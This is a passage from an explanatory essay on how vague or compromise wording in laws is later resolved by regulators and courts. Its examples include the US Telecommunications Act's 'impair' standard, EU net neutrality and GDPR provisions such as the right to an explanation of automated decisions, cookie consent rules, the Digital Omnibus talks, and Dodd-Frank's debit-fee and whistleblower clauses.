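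The FCC therefore had to try again, still without a definition. In 1999, the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, urged limits on the scope and duration of the leasing duties. The FCC added the word "materially" to its test and began to count alternatives outside the incumbent's network.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's "material" disadvantage standard, though it called it an improvement. New companies in any industry have higher costs at first than established ones. The court wanted the FCC to separate these ordinary disadvantages from those connected with natural monopoly, where a second network would be wasteful. Requiring a disadvantage to be "material" addressed only its size. The judges also held that the FCC had to weigh the benefits of leasing against its drawbacks, including a weaker incentive to invest, and consider differences between markets. They struck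 down a separate rule that let rivals rent just the high-frequency part of a telephone wire for broadband, because the FCC had not adequately considered competition from cable companies.

The word "impair" contains none of these requirements. The judges derived them from the purposes of the Act, as the Supreme Court had told the FCC to do. Those purposes conflicted, because Congress wanted rivals to enter quickly and also wanted companies to build new networks.

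The third attempt, the FCC's *Review of the Section 251 Unbundling Obligations of Incumbent Local Exchange Carriers* (2003), introduced a new test, a new list and a new role for state regulators. For switches that served households and small businesses, the FCC found newcomers impaired nationwide, mainly because of the cost of a "hot cut", the transfer of a customer's line to a rival's switch. Because this cost varied widely from place to place, the FCC told the states to end the duty wherever they found enough competition, for example three rivals with their own switches. If a state did not complete its analysis within nine months, the FCC would take over.

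"Again, regrettably, much of the resulting work is unlawful," Judge Stephen Williams wrote for the D.C. Circuit in March 2004. The statute gave the decision to "the Commission", and a federal agency cannot delegate such a power to state bodies outside its control without permission from Congress. Without the states' role, the FCC's nationwide finding was too broad to stand. The FCC had involved the states to meet the court's earlier demand for detail, and it lost because of that delegation, which had little to do with the meaning of "impair".

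In December 2004 the FCC changed its test once more. The new version let it draw conclusions about one market from competition in another, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Revised Unbundling Rules in TRO Remand* (2004), a law firm's note from the day of the vote. The FCC also ended the duty to lease switches used to serve ordinary customers, after a one-year transition. Companies on both sides sued again. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rules on 16 June 2006, when the clause was ten years and four months old. Judge Sentelle's opinion in *Covad Communications Company* began with the FCC's three earlier failures.

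### What the delay did to the newcomers

Every ruling changed what a newcomer could lease, so a company whose 2003 business plan depended on leased switches could lose the right to lease them a year later. The long-distance companies were affected most. AT&T had become a large seller of local service to households over leased equipment. In July 2004, four months after the D.C. Circuit's ruling and shortly after the government declined to appeal, AT&T announced that it would stop looking for new household customers. In 2005, the incumbent SBC bought AT&T, and Verizon, another incumbent, agreed to buy MCI, the other big long-distance company that had entered local markets.

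It is hard to say how much of this the litigation caused. Many small local telephone companies had already gone bankrupt in the crash of technology shares between 2000 and 2002, when investors stopped lending to them for reasons that had little to do with section 251. Mobile telephones and cable were also taking customers from all local telephone companies. The uncertainty harmed the incumbents too, because they had to share equipment under rules that might not last. They argued that this discouraged them from upgrading it. The FCC partly accepted that argument in 2003, when it limited the leasing duty for new fibre lines, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that limit.

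Still, the newcomers bore more of the risk. An incumbent that lost a round had to lease out equipment it already owned, while a newcomer that lost could be left without a product. The newcomers also lost some of what they had won as the dispute went on. The 1996 list was the most generous they ever had, and the rules that finally survived ended their access to the switches their household business depended on.

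### The pricing clause

The same conference wrote a pricing clause for the leased elements that was hardly more exact. Section 252(d) combined standards from the two bills. The price had to be based on cost and could include a reasonable profit. "Cost" can mean what a company paid for its equipment years ago or what the same job would cost now, a difference worth billions of dollars to the incumbents.

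The FCC chose the second meaning. It based prices on a hypothetical network built at the incumbent's existing sites with the most efficient technology then available. Both sides accepted that these prices would usually be well below what the incumbents had spent. The incumbents objected that they would never recover the money.

In 1997 the Eighth Circuit struck down this rule, holding that only the states had power over local prices. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Iowa Utilities Board*, holding that the FCC could design the method as long as the states used it to set the actual rates. The Eighth Circuit then rejected the method itself in 2000. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), six years after the FCC first chose it. Justice Souter, who had been on the losing side over "impair" three years earlier, wrote the opinion.

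The two vague terms were written in the same rush but led to opposite results, probably because they served different purposes. "Cost" required the FCC to choose a method, and the judges had only to decide whether its choice was reasonable. "Impair" was meant to restrict the FCC, and courts check whether a restriction has any effect. A regulator that interprets an open-ended limit in a way that gives it wide power is likely to lose, even before judges inclined to defer to it. The number of companies with something to lose made no difference, since the incumbents fought both rules to the end.

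### Zero-rating and the Open Internet Regulation

The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 led to a similar dispute, but with a different answer to who should fill the gap. The law concerns net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should carry all traffic alike. Most of the argument was about two practices, zero-rating and specialised services. Under zero-rating, a mobile operator does not count data used by certain apps, such as a music service, against the customer's monthly allowance. Specialised services, such as live television or voice calls on a 4G network, run over the same network as the internet, but the operator guarantees their quality. Critics feared that both practices would let operators favour their partners, while operators regarded them as ordinary commercial offers.

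The European Commission proposed the law in September 2013. The European Parliament voted in April 2014 for a text that defined net neutrality and put tight limits on specialised services. The Council preferred a looser text without these definitions. The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 30 June 2015, the last day of Latvia's presidency of the Council. The same package abolished most charges for using a mobile phone in another EU country, a popular measure that members of Parliament were eager to secure.

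The terms "zero-rating", "specialised services" and "net neutrality" do not appear in the resulting rules. Two provisions in Article 3 could each govern zero-rating. Article 3(2) lets operators and customers agree on prices and data volumes, as long as these agreements and other commercial practices do not limit customers' right to use the content and apps of their choice. Article 3(3) requires providers to treat all traffic equally. If zero-rating is a pricing issue under Article 3(2), a regulator has to examine each offer and its effects on the market, but if it is unequal treatment under Article 3(3), the operator breaks the law as soon as it starts the offer.

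The text was more detailed on specialised services, but it left open the hard judgement of which ones qualify. Article 3(5) doesn't name any. It allows services "other than internet access services" if they must be optimised to reach a specific level of quality, if the network has enough capacity and if ordinary internet access does not suffer.

Unlike the American conferees, the EU negotiators asked for a written interpretation from the start. The regulation required BEREC, the body in which the national telecom regulators cooperate, to issue guidelines by 30 August 2016. Nearly half a million people and organisations responded to the consultation on the draft. BEREC took a middle course on zero-rating. It treated an offer as unlawful if the operator blocked or slowed all other apps but kept the favoured ones running once the customer had used up the data allowance. It told regulators to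 assess most other offers case by case, considering the operator's size, the number of customers and the effect on choice. For specialised services, it told them to check whether the guaranteed quality was really necessary, and gave voice calls on 4G networks and live television as examples.

The guidelines do not bind courts, and in April 2017 a court in Rotterdam took the milder view of the regulation. It held that the Dutch ban on charging different prices for different internet traffic conflicted with the regulation, because the EU rules contained no general ban on zero-rating.

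The Court of Justice first interpreted the rules in a Hungarian case. Telenor sold two mobile packages, one for chat and social media apps and one for music and radio. When a customer had used up the allowance, Telenor slowed all other traffic but left the apps in the package at full speed. The Hungarian regulator ordered it to stop, and a Budapest court referred the dispute to the Court. Telenor argued that these were agreements with customers, so the regulator should have examined their effect on the market. On 15 September 2020 the Court held that selling such packages on a large scale could limit customers' rights under Article 3(2). It also held that slowing the other apps for commercial reasons broke Article 3(3), whatever the effect on the market. This agreed with BEREC's guidelines.

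The Court went further on 2 September 2021, in three German cases about zero-rating by Vodafone and Telekom Deutschland. The referring courts had asked only about particular conditions of the offers. Vodafone counted the otherwise exempt data when customers were abroad or shared their connection with another device, and Telekom slowed down video. The Court examined the offers themselves and found that an operator that does not count some partners' traffic is distinguishing between types of internet traffic on commercial grounds. This was incompatible with the duty to treat all traffic equally, so the conditions were incompatible too. On this reading, the price of traffic is part of its treatment, a view BEREC had declined to adopt five years earlier.

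Telekom had been selling its version of the offers since 2017. The German regulator ordered both companies to end them and to move existing customers off them by the end of March 2023. BEREC rewrote its guidelines in June 2022.

Read literally, the sentence negotiated in 2015 forbade the practice. The Council's side could accept it because the paragraph on prices seemed to leave room for commercial offers, and the Parliament's side could point to the word "equally". For about five years afterwards, regulators mostly accepted the milder reading, which favoured operators. The courts moved the American law in the incumbents' favour and the European law against the operators. It was hard to predict either outcome from the wording alone.

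The rulings did not cover specialised services, so BEREC's criteria remained the main guide to them. Mobile operators have since built 5G networks that can be divided into "slices", each with its own service quality, and have complained that they cannot tell which slices the regulation allows.

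## Disputes moved into the preamble or left to each country

EU negotiators who disagree about a rule can word the article vaguely. They can also put the rule in a recital or let each member state choose its own, and they did both in the GDPR.

A rule in a recital can only help interpret the articles, as the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) confirmed in a 1989 case about beef exports. It cannot override a clear article, so it matters most when the article is ambiguous.

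A national option, or opening clause, lets each EU country decide part of a binding rule, so the rule can have up to 27 versions. In a regulation, which applies directly in every country, the article may also set a default for countries that do nothing. A government that uses the option must stay within its limits and the rest of EU law. The Data Retention Directive, for example, let each country choose a storage period between six months and two years.

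### Four versions of the right to an explanation

Banks, insurers and public offices use software to decide who gets a loan, a policy or a benefit. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive restricted decisions taken entirely by computer and entitled people to learn the "logic involved". While negotiating the GDPR, which replaced the directive, the EU institutions disagreed over whether someone turned down by a computer could also demand an explanation of that decision.

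| Text | Decisions covered | Safeguards in the article | Right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, January 2012 | Based solely on automated processing | Human intervention, as an example | None |
| Parliament, March 2014 | Based solely or predominantly on it | Human assessment and an explanation | In the article |
| Council, June 2015 | Based solely on it | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view and to contest the decision | In a recital |
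| Final text, April 2016 | Based solely on it | As in the Council's text | In recital 71 |

The Council won on almost every point. Parliament kept its right to an explanation only in the preamble, where the Council had already been willing to put it. The parties had argued over profiling for years and agreed on the package only on 15 December 2015, but the compromise wording was at least six months old by then.

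Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", but no assessment appears earlier in the recital. The phrase comes from Parliament's draft, where it followed a requirement that a person assess the case. The final text omits that requirement, so it is unclear whether a company must explain every automated decision or only those an employee has reviewed.

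Article 22 of the final GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions without being asked, and Article 15 requires companies to provide it on request.

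### The academic dispute

Two months after the GDPR's adoption, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the law would in effect create such a right. They relied mainly on the law's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Most of their paper was about what this would demand of computer scientists, since people can follow a simple statistical model far more easily than a neural network. The legal argument was brief, but the claim spread quickly among researchers and journalists.

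Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), also at Oxford, rejected it in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision, and looked for a binding duty to do the second. Article 22 lists three safeguards, none of which is an explanation, and Recital 71 cannot add one because recitals are not binding. Parliament had tried and failed to add a right to an explanation to the article, which suggested that the omission was deliberate.

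That left Articles 13 to 15. Under Articles 13 and 14, a company normally informs people when it collects their data, before it has decided anything, so it can describe only the system in general. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but it has the same wording, and its phrase "envisaged consequences" also concerns the future. German courts had read the older right of access narrowly. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, to keep its scoring formula secret. Wachter and colleagues were not pleased with their conclusion and recommended that legislators move the right to an explanation from the recital into Article 22.

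In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that the right to explanation does not depend on the recital. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person who receives it, usually someone with no technical training, can use it to exercise other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also disputed the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a single decision. An ordinary trained model always gives the same output for the same input, so someone who understands how it works and knows which of their data it received can also see why it decided as it did.

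The two sides mostly agreed on what recital 71 could do but disagreed about whether the failure of Parliament's amendment should limit how the words that stayed in the articles were interpreted. The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in guidelines of February 2018, asking companies for a simple account of the reasons or criteria behind a decision but not requiring them to disclose the algorithm. The guidelines did not bind the courts, and the question was still open when the GDPR began to apply that May.

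### SCHUFA

The CJEU first answered in a case about the same credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but it called the factors and their weights trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

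If only the lender counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to tell OQ the logic behind her score, and the lender could not tell her because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), closed the gap in five steps:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
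2. The GDPR does not define "decision". The judges took a broad meaning from the article's reference to significant effects, and found it confirmed in recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure". The recital's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A credit score can therefore be a decision.
3. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, which nobody disputed.
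4. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.
5. A narrower reading would let companies avoid the article by dividing the work between an agency and a lender.

Calculating a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions even if the person never objects. An agency in SCHUFA's position must qualify for one of the three exceptions and give people who ask information about the logic behind the score.

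The Court gave recital 71 more weight than its status would suggest. It said a national law that authorises automated decisions "must" require the sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and protection against discrimination that the recital only recommends. But when the judges listed the personal rights such a law has to guarantee, they named human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to challenge the decision. They left out the right to an explanation, which appears in the same sentence of the recital.

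The ruling also limited how member states can use the exception for national law. Germany had a statute on the use of credit scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with Article 22. The CJEU held that a country using the exception must still respect the GDPR's general principles, and cannot decide in advance how to balance a company's interests against an individual's. The German government drafted a new scoring clause in 2024, but the bill lapsed when the parliament's term ended early.

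The ruling's reach depends on how much each lender relies on the score. According to a 2023 analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how much weight banks gave it. SCHUFA responded that for most of its customers the score was important but seldom decisive. If a lender can show that its staff really weigh other information, Article 22 may not apply to the score.

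### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too poor. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

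The judges first compared the GDPR's language versions of "meaningful information", some of which stress that the information must be useful and others that it must be relevant, and read them together. They then considered the duty, elsewhere in the GDPR, to communicate in a concise and intelligible form, and finally the purpose of the provision. According to a commentary by CDBF, a banking law centre in Geneva, they reasoned that the information is meant to let people state their view and contest the decision under Article 22, and concluded that Article 15 contains a genuine right to an explanation.

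The company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

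This is close to what Selbst and Powles argued in 2017. The idea of telling people what would have changed the result comes more from their opponents, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who proposed it with the computer scientist Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They presented it as something companies could offer even though the GDPR did not require it. For example, an applicant might learn that a somewhat higher income would have secured the loan.

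The CJEU derived the right to an explanation from two articles that all the institutions had accepted, not from the sentence that negotiators moved to the preamble. Recital 71 helped to widen the meaning of "decision" in SCHUFA, but the judges based their reading on the article and used the recital to confirm it. Parliament's defeat in 2015 did not stop the court from recognising the right, though it probably delayed it. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment came six years and nine months after the GDPR began to apply, and until then a company had a respectable legal argument for refusing an explanation.

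Legislators have since written the right into articles of other laws. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets borrowers ask for an explanation of an automated credit check, and the AI Act gives people a similar right for some decisions made with high-risk systems. A 2016 French law, passed before the GDPR applied, lets people ask a public office which data an algorithm used in their case and how much weight it gave that data.

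### The age of consent for online services

The GDPR also requires a parent's consent when an online service relies on consent to process a young child's data. In 2012 the Commission proposed an age limit of 13, the age in the American children's privacy law that most large services already followed. Parliament kept 13. The Council's text of June 2015 specified no age and left other EU or national law to determine when a child's own consent was valid.

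In the last days of the talks in December 2015, a draft with an age limit of 16 became public. Technology companies protested, as did child-safety specialists, who feared that teenagers would lose access to help and information or lie about their age. The negotiators kept 16 as the default and let each country lower it to 13. Jan Philipp Albrecht, Parliament's lead negotiator, blamed the governments, which he said had been unable to agree on 13. This was a late settlement of a subject that had been in the bill for almost four years, but the limit of 16 was new, and the Commission's impact assessment had not examined it.

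By 2023, all 27 countries had settled on an age.

| Age | Countries |
|---|---|
| 13 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Malta, Portugal, Sweden |
| 14 | Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Italy, Lithuania, Spain |
| 15 | Czech Republic, France, Greece, Slovenia |
| 16 | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia |

Two-thirds of the countries had lowered the age at which children can agree alone to the use of their data, and no single age applied in a majority of countries. Denmark then raised its limit from 13 to 15 in January 2024. A 14-year-old in Liège, Belgium, can agree alone to an app's use of her data, but in Aachen, just across the German border, she needs a parent's permission.

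The negotiators also left open which country's age applies when a company in one member state serves a child in another. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised that a company cannot always rely on the law of its home country, because some national laws refer to the company's location and others to the child's. A service that operates across the EU therefore has to find out where each young user lives as well as how old they are, and update its settings when a country changes its age threshold. WhatsApp avoided the problem in 2018 by raising its minimum age to 16 throughout Europe, then returned it to 13 in 2024.

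In its 2020 review of the GDPR, the Commission named countries' differing age limits for children's consent as an example of fragmentation that confuses families and makes cross-border business harder, but it did not estimate the cost. The harm is probably smaller than the variation suggests, because the age matters only when a company relies on consent. Companies that process data on another legal basis, such as a contract, don't need a parent's permission under this article, though they have other duties towards children.

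The same compromise also put an exception in the preamble that the article does not contain. Under recital 38, a child should not need a parent's consent for counselling or preventive services, such as a helpline for victims of abuse. A helpline that relies on the recital is probably safe, since no authority has much reason to pursue it, but a court could not enforce the recital alone.

### The cookie rule of 2009

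The article and the recital of the cookie rule supported different interpretations. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, for instance to remember a shopping basket or track the visitor across sites. Under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, a site had to inform visitors about cookies and offer them the right to refuse them. The EU revised the directive in 2009 as part of a package of telecom laws.

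In its first vote, in September 2008, Parliament asked for prior consent and specified in the same article that browser settings would count as consent. The Council preferred to keep the right to refuse. The final version of Article 5(3) allows a site to store or read information on a device only if the user "has given his or her consent" after receiving clear information, with an exception for cookies that a service strictly needs. The provision on browser settings moved to recital 66, which allows users to express consent through those settings where this is technically possible and effective. The recital still mentions "the right to refuse".

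Parliament could cite the article, while the advertising industry could cite the recital. When the Council adopted the text, thirteen governments, including those of Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, stated for the record that the new article did not change the existing system, in which users could refuse.

Because this was a directive, each country had to write the rule into its own law by May 2011, and the disagreement continued. The British regulator accepted implied consent, so a site could assume that visitors agreed if they had seen a notice and kept browsing. Germany did not change its law, because the government considered the existing Telemedia Act sufficient. That act allowed advertisers to build profiles under a pseudonym unless the user objected. The EU's national data protection authorities had taken the stricter view in 2010, advising that default browser settings were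 not consent because most people never change them.

In September 2013 the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery with two checkboxes on the entry page. To enter, visitors had to tick one, agreeing to advertising from sponsors. The other, for cookies that tracked their browsing, was already ticked. A federation of German consumer organisations sued, and the Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether leaving that box ticked counted as consent.

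The CJEU ruled on 1 October 2019 that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent. EU data protection law defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes. The judges reasoned that an indication requires some action, and that a site cannot know whether a visitor who left the box ticked had read it. They added that a site could no longer presume agreement, because the legislature had amended Article 5(3) to require users' consent instead of giving them a right to refuse. The GDPR, which also applied by then, supported the same conclusion, and its recital 32 expressly rules out pre-ticked boxes. The judges also required sites to tell visitors how long the cookies last and whether other companies can read them.

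This ruling contradicted the thirteen governments' reading. In May 2020 the German Federal Court of Justice interpreted the old Telemedia Act in line with the CJEU's answer. It treated a lack of consent as an objection, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. A new German law containing the consent rule took effect in December 2021, more than ten years after the deadline.

The CJEU had not been asked about browser settings, so its 2019 ruling left recital 66 unchanged. Sites asked each visitor directly for consent. Cookie banners were already common before the ruling, but afterwards their buttons had to offer a real choice. In 2017 the Commission proposed a new ePrivacy law that would have given browsers a larger role, but the EU institutions never agreed on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

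### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to reopen several of these settlements at once, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A separate proposal amended the AI Act. The data package would have changed three of the rules discussed above, or the concepts on which they depend:

- Article 22 would have become a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.
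- A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have required sites to respect a choice about tracking that users make once, for example in their browser.
- The definition of personal data would have become narrower, so that some information under a pseudonym would fall outside the GDPR.

The browser signal moved from Parliament's draft article of 2008 to a recital in 2009 and back into a proposed article, Article 88b, in 2025. Seven months later, the Council's text of 18 June 2026 removed that article after heavy lobbying in which Google played a central part, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. Germany and France had opposed the signal, warning that it would harm European businesses.

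In early 2026, the Council had already started to cut the other changes. Its first draft dropped those to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data, which the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, criticised the Council for shortening the reform's binding text, lengthening its recitals and leaving more of the interpretation to regulators. EDRi wanted a more limited reform and the blog wanted a bolder one, but both described the Council as retreating.

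The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org, the position keeps the existing consent rule for cookies but adds exceptions, including for measuring a site's audience and protecting device security. A site could not ask again for four months after a visitor accepts or refuses. Germany thought three months was enough, and had also wanted the Commission to study the effects of the change in advance.

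The Council's negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus leaves the definition of personal data formally unchanged and asks the European Data Protection Board for technical and legal advice on pseudonyms. It also lets companies train AI on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", though people have a right to object. The Council wants national portals for reporting cyber incidents instead of the single EU portal the Commission proposed, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. So the governments have again left part of the detail to a regulator and part to each country.

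Trilogues cannot begin until Parliament has a position. Two committees share the file, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts, according to *Ranking* (2026) by noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group. In October the political groups were still far apart, and observers expected a position in February 2027.

In March, the EU's heads of government asked for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026). The data package will miss that date. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice published on 7 December by Sweden's main business lobby, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the European People's Party. For now, the GDPR's articles on automated decisions and children's consent remain in force as written, as does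 the 2009 cookie rule, and the courts' interpretations of them still apply.

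## Drafting mistakes and how courts read them

A drafting mistake is wording that no party wanted, unlike the cookie compromise, which gave each party some of the words it wanted. It can happen when someone deletes one phrase too many, cites the wrong section, or adds a clause without checking it against a definition several pages earlier.

Drafting mistakes are hard to prove because legislators rarely write down what a phrase is supposed to mean before anyone disputes it. Once the phrase is worth money, the side that gains from it will deny that it was a mistake. Researchers have counted drafting errors in Senate bills, but they can count only the errors that somebody noticed.

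American judges correct drafting errors when there is little doubt about what Congress meant. In 1916 Congress let national banks in small towns sell insurance. Misplaced quotation marks in the printed act made this permission look like part of a section that Congress rewrote two years later without it. Read literally, the text meant that Congress had repealed the permission by accident. In 1993 the Supreme Court unanimously decided that the marks were a clerk's mistake and that the permission was still law.

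Courts are much less willing to correct a drafting mistake when the text makes sense as it stands. In 1994 Congress revised a clause on paying lawyers in bankruptcy cases and dropped the words that covered the debtor's own lawyer, leaving a list without an "or" before its last item. The Supreme Court agreed in 2004 that the sentence was ungrammatical but applied it as written, and said Congress should amend the law if it had meant something else.

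Neither ruling depended on how fast Congress had worked. A judge who learns that negotiators rushed a clause has a reason to suspect a mistake, but still has to decide how the clause would have read without one. Judges have faced this problem with two clauses of the Dodd-Frank Act, one on debit card fees and one on whistleblowers.

### The Durbin Amendment

When a customer pays by debit card, the customer's bank collects an interchange fee from the shop's bank, which passes the cost on to the shop. The card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, sets the fee. Before 2011 the networks kept raising it to persuade banks to issue more of their cards. By 2009 it averaged 44 cents, or 1.15 per cent of the average purchase, and brought the banks $16.2 billion a year, according to the *Order Granting Corner Post, Inc.'s Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of North Dakota,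 2025).

Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois proposed a limit on debit card interchange fees during the floor debate on the Dodd-Frank bill, and the Senate adopted it by 64 votes to 33 on 13 May 2010. The House bill had nothing on the subject, so this was a late insertion. In June the conference committee exempted government benefit cards and many prepaid cards, and allowed a higher fee to cover fraud prevention.

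The final text applies to banks with at least $10 billion in assets. Their fee must be "reasonable and proportional" to what the transaction costs them. Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to write the standard, and to distinguish between two kinds of cost:

- The Fed must count the "incremental cost" of the bank's part in the authorization, clearance or settlement of a particular transaction. These are the steps in which the bank approves the payment, receives the shop's formal request for the money and transfers it.
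- It must not count "other costs incurred by an issuer which are not specific to" a particular debit transaction. The issuer is the customer's bank.

Some costs seem to fit neither description. If a thief uses a stolen card, the bank may lose the price of the purchase. That loss is specific to one transaction, but it is arguably not a cost of authorizing, clearing or settling the transaction. The amendment does not mention such costs.

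Some evidence suggests that this gap was a mistake. On 15 July 2010, the day of the Senate's final vote, Durbin described the excluded costs as those not specific to the authorization, clearance or settlement of a transaction. That wording would have closed the gap, but it is not in the law. However, a sponsor who speaks on the day of the vote may be trying to influence judges as much as to describe a shared understanding, and the banks' supporters in Congress had no reason to share his view.

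### From 12 cents to 24

In December 2010 the Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents. It allowed only those costs in the first category that vary with the number of transactions. According to the Fed's own survey, 12 cents would cover these costs for about 80 per cent of the affected banks.

The Fed's 12-cent proposal drew more than 11,500 comments. Merchants suggested 4 cents. Banks and networks wanted the Fed to count customer service, rewards programmes, fixed costs and a return on investment. Courthouse News, a legal news service, reports intense lobbying after the proposal.

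In July 2011 the Fed changed its reading of the amendment. It found the cost clauses ambiguous and decided that it could allow any cost Congress had not prohibited. It added fixed processing costs, the fees banks pay to networks, the cost of monitoring transactions for fraud, and fraud losses. The cap rose to 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase. A bank that meets the Fed's fraud-prevention standards can charge one cent more, according to Cedar News' *Court Invalidates Regulation II Debit Card Interchange Fee Cap* (2026).

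On a $40 purchase, 0.05 per cent is 2 cents, so the most a bank can collect is 21 + 2 + 1 = 24 cents, twice the amount first proposed.

| Fee or cap | Amount on a $40 purchase |
|---|---|
| Average fee in 2009, before the law | About 44 cents |
| Merchants' suggestion, 2011 | 4 cents |
| Fed's proposal, December 2010 | 12 cents |
| Fed's final rule, July 2011 | 24 cents |
| Fed's proposal of November 2023 | 17.3 cents |

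Americans made 37.6 billion debit payments in 2009, so each cent of the fee cap was worth up to $376 million a year, although the cap did not cover smaller banks. The Fed's 2023 proposal kept its reading of the law and lowered the cap because banks' costs had fallen.

### Two missing commas

Several merchant groups sued, led by NACS, the convenience stores' trade association. Richard Leon, a federal trial judge in Washington, sided with them in *NACS v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2013). He ruled that the Durbin Amendment unambiguously let the Fed count only the incremental costs of processing a transaction.

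In March 2014 the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in *NACS v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*. The case depended largely on how to read the word "which" in the second cost category. If the words after it define the excluded costs, Congress excluded only the other costs that are not specific to a transaction, and fraud losses fall into a third category that the Fed may count or leave out. If those words merely describe all other costs as not specific to a transaction, Congress excluded all of them and there is no third category.

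Judge David Tatel, who wrote the opinion, gave the example "the cars which are blue have sunroofs". This can mean that only the blue cars have sunroofs, or that all the cars are blue and have sunroofs. Careful writers usually prevent the confusion by using "which" with commas for a description and "that" without commas for a definition. Congress had written "which" without commas, so the word supported the merchants' reading, while the missing commas supported the Fed's.

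The judges gave more weight to the punctuation than to the word "which". The style guides they consulted require commas around a clause that only describes, but treat the choice between "which" and "that" as a preference. Congress had also ignored this preference elsewhere in the amendment. To make networks compete, it had told the Fed to stop banks from limiting a card to two or more networks "which are owned" by the same company. If that clause only described networks, without limiting the rule to those with the same owner, no card could work on any network, and debit cards would become "useless chunks of plastic".

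The merchants also argued that the instruction to "distinguish between" one set of costs and "other costs" must cover all costs. Tatel replied with the example of a deal that requires a baseball card collector to hand over all rookie cards and forbids handing over other cards less than five years old. The collector can still include a non-rookie card from 1960 without breaking the deal.

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the choice was the Fed's. The court did not decide whether the Fed's reading was the best one, and conceded that the Fed could probably have adopted the merchants' reading. The judges sent back only one item, the cost of monitoring transactions, for a better explanation, which the Fed published in 2015. The Supreme Court declined to hear the merchants' appeal on 20 January 2015, according to SCOTUSblog's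 case page for *NACS v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*.

Tatel wrote that Congress had put the Fed and the courts "in a real bind", and that the confusing language was perhaps unsurprising in an amendment "crafted in conference committee at the eleventh hour". But this observation did not affect the result, and he added in the same passage that neither agencies nor courts may disregard a law because it is poorly drafted.

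His account of the timing is also only partly right. The Senate's May text already contained the two cost categories in almost the same words. The conference committee had about six weeks after the Senate vote to notice and close the gap, so the disputed sentence came more from the floor amendment than from the last night of the talks.

### The whistleblower clause

In 2015 another appeals court based part of its argument on a provision's late drafting. The Dodd-Frank Act rewards people who report violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, and forbids employers to retaliate against them. It defines a whistleblower as someone who gives such information "to the Commission". Another paragraph lists three kinds of conduct for which an employer may not punish a whistleblower, and the third is disclosures that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act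 requires or protects. That law, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, also protects employees who report fraud only to their bosses.

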